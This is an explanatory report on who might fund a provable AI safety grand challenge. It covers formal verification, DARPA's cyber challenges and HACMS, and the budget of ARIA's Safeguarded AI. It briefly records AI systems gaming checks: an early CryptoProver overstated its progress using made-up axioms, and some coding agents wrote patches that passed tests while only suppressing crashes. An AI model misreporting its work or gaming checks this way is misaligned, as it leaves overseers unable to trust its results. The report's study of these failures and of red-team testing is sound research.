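# Who would fund a provable AI safety grand challenge, and at what scale

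## What a guaranteed-safe AI challenge is and how sponsors pay for one

A provable AI safety grand challenge is a public competition in which teams build AI systems, or use AI to build software, and back their safety claims with mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The organiser publishes a technical goal and fixed rules, and sponsors put up money for the teams that reach the goal or rank highest. The idea combines prizes, which governments and foundations have long used to draw inventors to hard problems, with computer scientists' decades of work proving that particular programs do what they should.

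For example, a challenge could ask each team for a parser for network messages and a proof that it rejects every malformed one. The parser checks whether a message is well formed before any other code handles it. A cloud provider's servers receive messages from untrusted machines, so if the programmer has left out one check, an attacker can craft a message that makes the parser read or write memory it should never touch, and may then take over the server.

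Testing cannot show that a program behaves correctly on every possible input, because even a 100-byte message can take more than 10^240 different values, and a tester can try almost none of them. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, with a computer checking the proof. The specification states precisely what the program must and must not do.

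Microsoft Research's *EverParse* describes a tool that does this for parsers. An engineer writes down the message format: for instance, a size field of at most 1,024, followed by messages that fill exactly that many bytes, each with a tag that fixes the layout of the rest. From this description the tool generates a parser in the programming language C, along with a proof of its correctness. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, a 2026 paper that applies the tool to access requests, states the theorem for every string of bytes $b$ and every length $\ell$:

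$$V(b,\ell) = \text{true} \iff |b| \ge \ell \ \text{ and the fields of } b[0..\ell) \text{ satisfy } C$$

Here $V$ is the parser and $C$ is the list of constraints in the specification. The theorem also guarantees that the parser reads only the bytes it was given and always finishes.

Competition rules need the "if and only if". A parser that rejects everything also rejects every malformed message, so rules that required only rejection would oblige the sponsor to pay for a useless program. Experts can miss this kind of gap. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. The rules also have to define "malformed". *VUPER* (2026), for example, which verifies a parser for a standard family of binary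 formats, uses a looser correctness condition for messages with extensions that the parser does not know.

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write proofs and a small trusted program checks every step. Lean and Rocq are two examples. EverParse uses another, F\*, which passes much of the work to an automatic solver named Z3, so anyone relying on the proof has to trust Z3 as well. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents removed the need to trust Z3 for the code under study by building verified checkers for solvers' answers. An organiser would have to say in the rules which tools it trusts.

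A verified parser is no longer a hard enough target. Microsoft specified more than a hundred kinds of message for the network switch inside its Hyper-V virtualisation software, and the EverParse tool generated about 30,000 lines of verified C from those specifications. According to LangSec, a workshop on secure parsing, EverParse code is now the first to process every network packet passing through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Writing the specification took the most work, about one person-year by the estimate of Ramananandro, one of the tool's developers. AI has since begun to do this work too. Lahiri reports that a system named 3DGen turned the prose of internet standards into verified parsers for 20 network formats.

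### World model, specification and verifier

The phrase "guaranteed safe AI" comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They use it for a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure of;
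- a **safety specification**, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a checkable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The certificate can be a full proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate of that bound that converges as computing time grows. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check), and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. The parser's proof would rate about 9.

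Its world model is very simple. An attacker can send any bytes and change them in memory while the parser is reading, so EverParse code reads each byte at most once. The model excludes hardware faults, which attackers have exploited to break formally verified systems.

For systems that act in the physical world, the guarantee depends much more on the world model. If a proof covers $n$ steps and the world model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each one, the specification holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 37%, even if the proof is correct.

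### What teams could prove now

A challenge could require proofs about ordinary software written by AI, about a controller that contains a neural network, or about the behaviour of a general AI model. These three options have very different prospects.

AI can already verify some ordinary software. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI system, CryptoProver, verified a cryptographic library used in the Signal messaging app in 11.4 hours, for $466.99 in model fees. It started from top-level specifications and a library of trusted facts. The older benchmark is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proof took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many AI agents building a 1.6-million-line proof of xv6,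 a small teaching kernel.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measure of the limits, using a benchmark that already looks much like a competition. The organisers fix the specifications for 43 software repositories, and an AI agent has to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, completed 27 repositories with 90 minutes for each. It proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but the ones it missed tended to depend on properties shared across a whole repository. Stronger models have come out since August, so I would treat 27 as a lower bound.

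AI-written proofs can still fail in two ways. The first is cheating, which mechanical checks can catch. An early version of CryptoProver reported 97.1% of the library finished, but an audit then found 11 "proofs" that rested on axioms the AI had made up. The second is a valid proof of the wrong thing. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI-written security software in which a faulty key derivation passed every proof obligation, and no proof checker will find this kind of error. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann therefore treats specifications and assumptions as the things people most need to audit.

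Neural controllers can currently be proven safe only for fairly small systems with well-understood dynamics. A controller reads the state of a machine, issues a command, and then reads the new state that the command helped to produce. Existing tools can check the network by itself, but safety depends on the whole loop. Tools that follow the loop step by step accumulate approximation errors. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, these errors limit the tools to finite time horizons.

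A barrier certificate is one way around the problem. It is a function of the system's state that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never goes from zero or negative to positive in a single step. Checking one step from every state is therefore enough to show that the system never becomes unsafe. Such functions get harder to find and check as systems grow. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) say in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* that exact methods can be hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. Ammann thinks it may be intractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and hopes instead to train AI to find certificates that a small, trusted program can check.

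Nobody has a satisfactory statement of safety to prove about a general AI model. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Filtering outputs also has a mathematical limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that if no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary output is permitted, then no filter on a fully general generator can be exact. In that case, a filter that lets nothing forbidden through must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The result does not rule out proofs of narrower properties, and in principle a fixed limit on output length avoids it. So far, methods such as *BEAVER* (2025) can compute provably sound bounds on probabilities in a language model's responses, which is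 far short of proving a model safe.

A challenge launched now could set demanding software targets and perhaps add a track for small controllers, but such targets may not measure AI safety.

### How the money reaches teams

Sponsors have six main ways to pay, and they differ mostly in who bears the loss if the work fails.

| Form of payment | What triggers it | Who bears the loss if the work fails |
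|---|---|---|
| Grant | The sponsor approves a research proposal | Sponsor |
| Milestone contract | The team delivers an agreed result | Sponsor for finished stages, team for the rest |
| Stipend | The organiser selects the team to compete | Sponsor, up to the stipend |
| Guaranteed prize | The team ranks among the best at the deadline | Sponsor, who pays even for a weak winner |
| Conditional prize | The team reaches a set level of performance | Teams; the sponsor keeps the purse |
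| In-kind contribution | The team receives credits, computing time or staff help | Sponsor, for whatever the help cost to provide |

Challenge Works has run more than 100 challenge prizes. The purest conditional prize in its handbook, *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026), is the Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance, which offered £8m for a test that could tell a bacterial from a viral infection in under an hour. The organisers did not know whether anyone would win, and the competition stayed open for almost ten years before they paid the grand prize in 2024. Few teams can work that long without funding, so promising entrants also received three rounds of seed funding. According to the handbook, prizes more commonly go to whoever scores best at a deadline.

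Formal proofs suit conditional prizes unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, leaving the judges to assess the quality of the specification. But competitors have up-front costs, so a university group with no savings needs a stipend or a grant before it can compete. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* reports that experts see prizes as an alternative to grants and contracts, "not a substitute" for them.

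### Why headline sums mislead

A sponsor announces a sum by making it public, then awards it to named recipients, and finally pays it to them. Under US budget law, the Congressional Budget Office similarly separates the authority to spend money from obligations, which commit it, and outlays, which use it. The gap between the amounts announced and paid can be large. Challenge Works' *10 Year Report* counted £77.9m distributed to innovators and another £82.4m still to be won, so less than half of the total had been paid. Sponsors can also change their plans, as ARIA did when it moved £18m earmarked for machine learning to other work.

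A federal agency running a competition under the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* section may not announce it until all the cash prize money has been appropriated or committed in writing by an outside funder. This secures the money but doesn't guarantee that any team will win it.

A purse is also smaller than the budget of the programme around it, which has to cover design, judging, publicity, support for the teams and, in a verification challenge, writing the specifications. The purse in turn is larger than the top prize. One Challenge Works competition on plastic waste in Africa had a purse of £3.75m and a final prize of £1m, so it can look nearly four times as big when a press release quotes the purse instead of the final prize.

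Credits are the hardest to value. A company that donates $1m of model credits at list price usually gives up less than $1m, because the list price normally includes a margin and some credits go unused. Teams can spend the credits only on model use. At CryptoProver's rate, $1m of credits would pay for about 2,100 runs like the one on Signal's library, but it couldn't pay the engineers who write the specifications.

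A fair comparison therefore gives the currency, year and stage of every sum, and treats a sum as only announced unless there is evidence that the sponsor awarded or paid it. It compares prize purses separately from whole-programme costs. It also lists credits and other in-kind help outside the cash total, at the value the giver states.

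## What DARPA has spent on cyber challenges and verified software

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has paid for both parts of a provable safety challenge, competitions and proofs, in separate programmes. It ran two grand challenges for machines that find and repair security flaws, and it hired contractors to prove that the software in drones and helicopters would withstand hackers. All sums below are in US dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

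### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2013 to 2016

DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013 to find out whether a machine could find a flaw in an unfamiliar program, write a patch and install it on a live network without human help. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event* reports that 104 teams registered in 2014 and that 28 of them got through two dry runs to the qualifying round. Seven teams reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, where their machines attacked one another and defended themselves for most of a day.

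The machines worked on DECREE, a small Linux-based operating system that DARPA supplied, running programs that nobody outside the organisation had analysed. A machine proved that it had found a flaw by using the flaw against a rival, and it lost points if its own patches stopped its software from working. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the scoring multiplied everything else by availability. A team therefore could not win by making its programs safe but useless, which is the same loophole that the "if and only if" in the parser theorem closes.

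The three highest scorers received guaranteed prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000, as DARPA's *CGC*, the agency's summary of the programme, records. DARPA had already given each of the seven finalists $750,000 to prepare, or $5.25 million in all. Communications of the ACM puts the budget for the whole challenge at $55 million. That figure rests on a single news article, and DARPA's summary gives only the prizes, so the ratios below are approximate. Assuming that the budget included the payments to teams, they come to:

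$$\frac{3.75}{55} \approx 7\% \qquad\qquad \frac{3.75 + 5.25}{55} \approx 16\%$$

The share that reached teams was probably higher than 16%. InformationWeek's *DARPA Cyber Defense Challenge* describes two entry tracks, one of which required competitors to cover their own costs. DARPA funded some competitors in the other track well before the final. For example, University of Virginia's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge* lists a DARPA award of $719,144 that began in May 2014. The university later reached the final in a joint team with the company GrammaTech. Five awards of that size would add $3.6 million, or 6 to 7 percentage points.

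Even then, roughly three-quarters of the budget went on something other than teams. There is no itemised account, but some of the purchases were on view in Las Vegas. DARPA supplied a supercomputer for each finalist and isolated the machines on a stage, with a disc-changing robot as their only data link to the outside. It also commissioned visualisation software so that an audience of thousands could follow the 96 rounds, with help from two commentators. A proof competition could skip nearly all of this, but someone would still have to write custom software, because entrants need problems they have never seen.

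ForAllSecure, a small Pittsburgh company, won the $2 million first prize with a system called Mayhem. Mayhem scored 270,042 points, against 262,036 for second place and 254,452 for third, and beat the last-placed team by less than 11%. The fourth-placed team won nothing, though it scored nearly as well as the winner. The next day, Mayhem competed against the best human teams in the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, the annual hackers' conference, and finished last out of 15.

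Mike Walker, who ran the programme, called the result a "clear proof of principle" that machine-speed defence was possible (DARPA, 2016). He hadn't promised that the machines would beat people, and the evidence supports his claim. The machines wrote 421 pieces of security software during the game and found flaws that the designers hadn't planted. One found a version of "crackaddr", a bug in the Sendmail mail program that researchers had written papers about because automated tools kept missing it. DARPA also wanted the challenge to create a lasting research community, and at least one sign suggests that it did. Shellphish, the university team that came third in 2016, was a finalist again nine years later.

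### How the AI Cyber Challenge divided $29.5 million

DARPA ran the second competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025 with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), its counterpart for medicine. Entrants had to build a "cyber reasoning system" that combined large language models with older program-analysis tools. Once started, the system had to find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help.

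DARPA's *AIxCC*, the programme page, gives the cumulative purse as $29.5 million, of which $7 million was for small businesses. The published parts add up to that total exactly:

$$7.0 + (7 \times 2.0) + 8.5 = 29.5$$

| Part of the purse | Sum | When | How it worked in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business awards | $7 million | Opening phase | Stipend |
| Semifinal awards | $14 million ($2 million to each of seven teams) | August 2024 | Guaranteed prize that also financed a second year of work |
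| Final | $8.5 million ($4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million) | August 2025 | Guaranteed prize |

DARPA calls all of this prize money, but only 29% of it depended on the final, so the headline figure overstates what DARPA offered for winning. A team that reached the final had $2 million even if it then scored almost nothing, and the winner collected $6 million from the last two stages. Paying teams before the final is a sensible way to run a two-year competition, for the same reason that the Longitude Prize had to give promising entrants seed funding.

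When DARPA announced the winners in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), it said that it and ARPA-H would add $1.4 million for finalists who integrate their technology into software that critical infrastructure relies on. Added to the $29.5 million purse, this brought the announced total to $30.9 million.

The other is $20 million that ARPA-H announced when it joined the competition. The three parts of the purse add up to the full $29.5 million, so that figure already includes any ARPA-H money spent on prizes and excludes any spent on other things. ARPA-H also funded a research study of the competition, and the organisers chose some of the target software because hospitals depend on it. It isn't clear how the $20 million was split between prizes and running costs, so adding it to the purse to get $49.5 million would be a mistake, as some of the money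 could be counted twice.

Neither the agency's announcements nor a search for its budget documents for fiscal 2025 and 2026 turned up the full cost of the AI Cyber Challenge. It very likely cost far less than the roughly $180 million implied by the earlier challenge's ratio, under which $29.5 million would be 16% of the budget. The second challenge used rented cloud machines, existing open-source programs and model credits donated by AI companies, whereas the first had to supply its own hardware and a new operating system. The 7% and 16% figures are best read as specific to one unusually theatrical competition, and a challenge run on cloud servers should be able to pass on a much larger share of its budget to its teams.

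### What the organisers had to build

The fullest account of the work behind the competition comes from Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. They are insiders, including members of the winning team, two other finalist teams and Kudu Dynamics, which organised the competition, and the winning team helped fund the study. But they used the official database of scores and logs and all seven teams' code, and some of their findings are unflattering to everyone involved.

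DARPA and Kudu Dynamics needed two years and more than 100 collaborating organisations to run the competition. Their largest job was writing the problems. For the final they prepared 48 scored challenges based on 24 open-source projects, ranging from an image-metadata library of 16,000 lines to Wireshark, a network analyser of 4.9 million lines. They inserted 63 vulnerabilities of 34 types. They wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on old flaws, because the published originals might have been in a language model's training data. In 16 challenges the flaw could be anywhere in the project. In the other 32, teams had to find what was wrong with a proposed change to the code. The organisers planted no flaws in eight of those 32, to test whether the systems would find real bugs.

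The organisers also sent the systems 13 automated security alerts, five of them false, and asked them to identify the real ones. They had prepared five more challenges but had to leave them out of the scoring because the projects lacked a harness, the small program that feeds test inputs to the code.

A proof competition would use specifications instead of the planted flaws. The specifications would probably need even more care, because a planted flaw only has to be real and findable.

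Turning the submissions into a ranking was a separate design problem. The organisers set the points according to how much of a developer's time each kind of answer would save:

- an input that triggers the flaw earned 1 to 2 points;
- a working patch earned 3 to 6;
- a correct verdict on an alert earned 0.5 to 1;
- a bundle linking the findings about one flaw earned up to 7 points, or lost up to 7 if any link was wrong.

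Answers lost value with time, down to half the points at the deadline. To discourage guessing, the rules also scaled a team's score on each challenge by its accuracy there. Zhang and colleagues report that a team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost 6% and one with 40% lost 13%. These values fit the multiplier

$$M = 1 - (1 - r)^4,$$

where $r$ is the fraction of submissions that were correct. The curve is nearly flat near the top and steepens as accuracy falls, so a team could afford a few speculative attempts but not a flood of them. With proofs there is less need for such a rule, because a team can run the proof assistant itself before it submits anything.

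The semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven and exposed two mistakes. First, a team got credit for a patch only if it had also produced an input that triggered the flaw, so a system that was good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them scored badly. In the final, the organisers tested every patch against the triggering inputs from all the teams. Second, each software project had its own arrangements for building and testing, and teams spent a lot of engineering effort adapting to them one at a time. For the final, the organisers moved all the projects to OSS-Fuzz, an existing system for testing open-source projects automatically. They also dropped the semifinal's restrictive sandbox and let each team run its own cloud machines within a fixed budget.

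Teams had three unscored practice rounds, with a separate set of problems, before the scored round. According to the announcement of the final's rules (DARPA, 2025), teams would get back the data from their own system after each round so that they could fix what had gone wrong. The results of the final show that even four rounds in one year did not give teams enough practice.

Zhang and colleagues would change the logging, which the organisers had built to keep score in real time and which left the researchers unable to tell why a system had failed. They also suggest that organisers enter a simple baseline system of their own. This would cost a sponsor little, and without it nobody can tell how much of a winning performance resulted from the prize money and how much a team could have achieved with existing tools.

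### What the final produced

The systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. They also found bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 on the day of the results, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects, 12 of them patched.

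According to the researchers, each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits for the final, but DARPA's figures for the donated credits imply more. No team used up either allowance.

| Team | Score | Final prize | Cloud computing | Model use | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $4 million | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $3 million | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
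| Theori | 210.7 | $1.5 million | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | none | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | none | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | none | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | none | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 |

Together the seven teams spent about $355,500 on compute, equal to 4% of the final's prize money, so compute was a minor expense next to two years of engineers' salaries. Teams that spent more did not reliably rank higher. The biggest spender won, but Theori came third while spending less than a third as much, and it scored the most points per dollar.

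DARPA's announcement gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task, but a task must be a smaller unit of work than securing a piece of software. Dividing the total cost by seven teams and the 53 challenges that the organisers prepared gives about $960 for each attempt. Dividing it by the 43 flaws that the teams patched gives nearly $8,300 per flaw, although that is a harsh measure because the seven teams were duplicating one another's work.

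Reliability decided most of the ranking. Wireshark alone needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, and it probably disabled the systems of both Trail of Bits and Theori, whose scores stopped climbing partway through. Lacrosse ran out of memory on the one machine that scheduled all its other work. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission code. Even the winner failed on every challenge from one Java project without noticing. The accuracy rule took 16.3 points off Theori's score, leaving it 8.7 behind Trail of Bits. Without that penalty, Theori would have come second and won $1.5 million more.

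Zhang and colleagues later ran standard tools on the problems to see how hard they had been. Fuzzing, bombarding a program with semi-random inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63 flaws by itself. Two simple AI coding agents repaired 31 and 33. The researchers conclude that a system that applied these basic techniques and kept running would have finished in the top three. They tested each tool alone and in ideal conditions, which is much easier than handling dozens of challenges at once, but the finding still suggests that DARPA's prize money paid largely for reliable engineering. That may well have been the right thing to buy, but a sponsor who wants a scientific advance would need harder problems.

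The most important result for anyone planning a competition about proofs is that many of the coding agents' patches passed every automatic check but were still wrong. Two experts read these patches and found errors in 20 of one agent's 53 and 26 of the other's 57. Some only suppressed the crash, for example by capping the number of times a loop could run when the real fault was that it never ended. Another stopped a crash in an image library but got the colours wrong at the edges of pictures. The better finalists had much lower error rates, but 16% of the winner's patches and 21% of the runner-up's were still incorrect.

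Formal verification would catch such errors only if the specification covered them. The patch with the wrong colours would have met a specification that only required the image library never to read outside its memory. Rejecting it would have required a specification of the correct colours. Manually checking each agent's patches took a person-week, which is practical for 50 patches but not for 50,000, so there is a good case for paying for good specifications once and having a machine do the checking from then on.

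All the finalists had agreed beforehand to release their systems as open-source software. Four did so on the day of the results, and the others were to follow within weeks. The agreement covered the losing entries as well as the winner, but the code is hard for small projects to use. The systems were built for clusters of cloud machines with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while the volunteer who maintains a small library usually has one computer and no budget. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a barrier to adoption and suggest adding a track with tight resource limits. DARPA's extra $1.4 million addresses the same problem by paying teams to do the integration themselves.

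### HACMS: paying for proofs by contract

During the first challenge, DARPA was also paying researchers to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. This programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), offered no prize. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes it in detail from the sponsor's perspective.

DARPA started from two existing successes: the seL4 kernel and CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs faithfully. seL4 took 20 person-years of proof work, 11 for the proof itself and nine for improving the tools. CompCert took three person-years. The authors say both were crucial to the decision to fund HACMS because they gave the agency some confidence that the programme could work.

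The program began by giving a red team of professional penetration testers six weeks to attack the unmodified vehicles, with access to their documentation and source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one demonstration, they connected to a small quadcopter in flight, instructed it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

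The researchers then worked in three 18-month phases, returning the vehicles to the red team at the end of each. In the first phase, they rebuilt the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, largely in new programming languages that rule out memory errors by design. They proved that attacks exploiting such errors could not work, that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The new version had only about 80% of the original's GPS waypoint navigation. The red team spent another six weeks on it, again with all the source code, and could not break in.

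The second phase was harder because few real systems can be rewritten from scratch. The researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer to separate the verified code from an unverified Linux system that ran the camera. Boeing did much the same on an unmanned helicopter big enough to carry two people. This time the red team started with full administrator control of the Linux system. During a flight, they destroyed the camera software, as expected, but could not affect anything that kept the aircraft flying. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

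In the third phase the team added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software if the vehicle starts to leave a set area. It worked even when an insider had loaded malicious code or a camera came from its supplier with malware. By then DARPA was also paying for studies of how to use the methods in satellites, ships' control systems and military trucks.

These strong results depend on assumptions the programme made at the outset. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attackers who could physically reach the vehicle. An attacker could still jam the radio. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge how much such assumptions matter, and give CompCert as an example. When another researcher tested a range of C compilers with random programs, he found bugs in CompCert too, but only in the parts that the proof had assumed were correct. He found none in the verified core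 after six years' worth of processor time.

DARPA's budget documents show part of the programme's budget. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2014) lists $16.1 million for fiscal 2013. The following year's document lists $23.9 million for 2014 and $24.0 million for 2015, and requests $34.5 million for 2016. The first three years come to $64.0 million, and the request would bring the total to $98.5 million. The programme's phases added up to four and a half years, so the whole programme may have cost more. These are budgeted amounts, not actual spending, and they can change. The earlier document had planned $29.0 million for 2015, $5 million more than the later one lists.

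Three years of HACMS cost more than the entire Cyber Grand Challenge. The public heard more about the challenge almost entirely because of its format, a contest on a stage with commentators and a $2 million prize for the winner. The evidence is stronger that HACMS changed what engineers can build.

### PROVERS, expMath and CLARA

HACMS relied on a small supply of experts. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that fewer than 5,000 people in the world were trained in formal methods, many of them researchers with doctorates. DARPA has been trying to ease that constraint ever since. A timeline in Fisher (2025), a conference keynote, shows formal-methods programmes through the following decade, including one on secure parsers and another on assembling evidence that software is safe.

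DARPA announced PROVERS, one of its more recent programmes, in *Pipelined Reasoning Of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS)* (2023) in March of that year, with proposals due in June. The programme focuses on "proof engineering". According to the programme page, DARPA's *PROVERS*, it aims to help developers construct software safely and make sure that it meets its stated requirements. If it works, ordinary engineering teams could keep proofs up to date as the code changes, whereas HACMS needed specialists.

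DARPA launched the third programme, expMath (Exponentiating Mathematics), in 2025 to develop an AI co-author for mathematicians that can break a problem into smaller results and prove them. The programme is only indirectly relevant to software, in that a system that can find mathematical proofs could in principle look for proofs about programs too. Without a budget figure for either PROVERS or expMath, any comparison between contracts and prizes has to rest on HACMS.

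CLARA, a programme that DARPA opened to proposals in 2026, comes closest to AI safety. It seeks high-assurance AI that combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning, for uses such as medical decisions and supply chains. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports that teams are paid at milestones, which include demonstrations, reports and taking part in competitive hackathons. DARPA is therefore still funding assurance through contracts, with competition as part of the contracted work.

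### Why DARPA bought proofs by contract and bug finding by prize

We have to infer DARPA's reasons from how the programmes worked. The most obvious difference is in who could have entered. Thousands of people practise finding bugs for fun at events like DEF CON, and more than 100 teams signed up for the first challenge. In 2012 very few groups could have verified an operating system, and they would have needed years of salaries before they had anything to submit. An open contest for verified software with a large prize at the end would have drawn a handful of entrants at best.

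The work also had to fit together. On the quadcopter, the Australian laboratory Data61 supplied the operating systems, the company Galois designed the programming languages, and Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built tools for reasoning about the whole design. Boeing had a proprietary helicopter that only some of the researchers could access. If these groups had been competing for a prize, each would have had to build all the parts itself, and probably none would have tried.

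Cyber challenges are also easier to judge than verified software. An organiser who plants 63 flaws knows what contestants should find, and an input that crashes a program demonstrates a flaw. HACMS had no predefined answers to check against. Each vehicle needed its own specification, and deciding what to specify was a large part of the research. Fisher and colleagues point out that correctness is easy to define for a compiler, whose output must mean the same as its input, and very hard to define for an operating-system kernel. They also advise against verifying existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. That advice suits a contractor with a long schedule better than a contestant who receives an unfamiliar program on the day of the contest.

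DARPA's contracts for proofs and its prizes for finding bugs overlapped. The challenges paid teams long before anyone won, and HACMS ended every phase with an attack. DARPA also ran a programme called VET to find hidden backdoors in ordinary computer equipment, with $18.0 million in fiscal 2014. That year, according to DARPA, the programme set its researchers against a second group of contractors hired to create the challenges. Paying both a blue team and a red team in this way is a workable model for testing safety claims that a proof assistant can't settle alone.

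AI has since weakened the case for contracts where the target is ordinary software. Agents like CryptoProver remove much of the start-up cost, so many more teams could now enter. An organiser can also fix the specifications in advance, as Vero's organiser did. Writing the specifications would be the organiser's main expense, much as DARPA's organisers had to write the 63 flaws before anyone could compete to find them.

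The reasons for funding work by contract still apply to machines that act in the physical world. Someone has to model the aircraft or the power grid, the owner may not want to share the details, and specialists with different skills have to work on the same system for years. A sponsor who wants guarantees for such machines should expect to pay for most of the work by contract, as DARPA did, and to reserve any prize for the parts that many teams can attempt on equal terms.

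## What ARIA has committed to Safeguarded AI, and how the plan changed

ARIA began with the harder half of the problem, AI that controls machines in the physical world, and turned to ordinary software after AI advanced faster than its plan had assumed. According to ARIA (2025), Parliament created the agency and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it, so the money is public. ARIA announced £59 million for the Safeguarded AI programme, which started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. All sums below are in pounds, not adjusted for inflation, and are announced amounts unless described as awarded or paid.

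Safeguarded AI's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Under the original plan, a powerful AI inside a secure facility would design narrower systems, such as a controller for part of the power grid, and supply a proof that each one met its safety specification. Only the narrower systems would be used outside. ARIA called this a gatekeeper. It planned to show that gatekeepers worked in valuable industries, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only in this way.

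### Where the £59 million was to go

ARIA ran separate funding calls for theory, software, machine learning and applications. It numbered these as technical areas but changed the numbering in 2026. "TA2" used to mean machine learning and now means applications, so older breakdowns are easy to misread. The table uses names instead of numbers, and a dash means that only funding aggregators give a sum.

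| Part of the programme | What the teams were to produce | Announced sum | Teams | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | A mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs | – | 22 funded | 15 projects active and 7 closed in August 2026 |
| Platform and interfaces | Software that stores and checks proofs, and tools for people to review them | £14.2m | 3 to 6 planned | ARIA later added money to tooling |
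| Social and institutional questions | Ways to decide which risks are acceptable and who oversees the tools | – | – | Call closed |
| Machine learning, phase 1 | Full proposals for phase 2 | £1m | Up to 5 | Teams wrote proposals |
| Machine learning, phase 2 | AI able to design systems and prove them safe | £18m | 1 planned, none funded | ARIA cancelled it in 2025 |
| Physical applications, phase 1 | Requirements and early designs for particular industries | – | 9 funded | Projects run to completion |
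| Physical applications, phase 2 | Deployable products | – | None funded | ARIA dropped it |
| Cybersecurity | Verified security software | £20m | 8 projects funded | Running, with a rolling call |

The £18 million and £20 million figures come from ARIA's own calls for proposals, and the £1 million figure comes from its list of open calls, *Funding opportunities*. The £14.2 million figure comes from *ARIA*, a notice of the call by Innovate UK Business Connect, the networking arm of Britain's innovation agency. Projects under that call were to last 27 or 30 months, with a decision after the first 12 on whether each should continue.

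Ammann's programme lists 22 theory teams from universities, small companies and independent research. Together they were to write one document, about as long as a dissertation, defining the languages that the rest of the programme would use. Their grants varied widely. The University of Oxford reports awards of £682,000 for work on probability, £234,000 for certifying AI agents and £85,000 for specifying how distributed processes communicate. These are the only sums in the ledger known to have been awarded to named projects.

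The nine teams in physical applications had to start by finding out what customers needed from tools built with a gatekeeper, according to the official notice on Find a Tender, the UK's public procurement site. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes one team's work on AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries to help balance the grid. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

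The four known sums use up nearly all of the headline figure. The £18 million still counts, because ARIA moved it to other work inside the programme:

$$59 - (14.2 + 1 + 18 + 20) = 5.8$$

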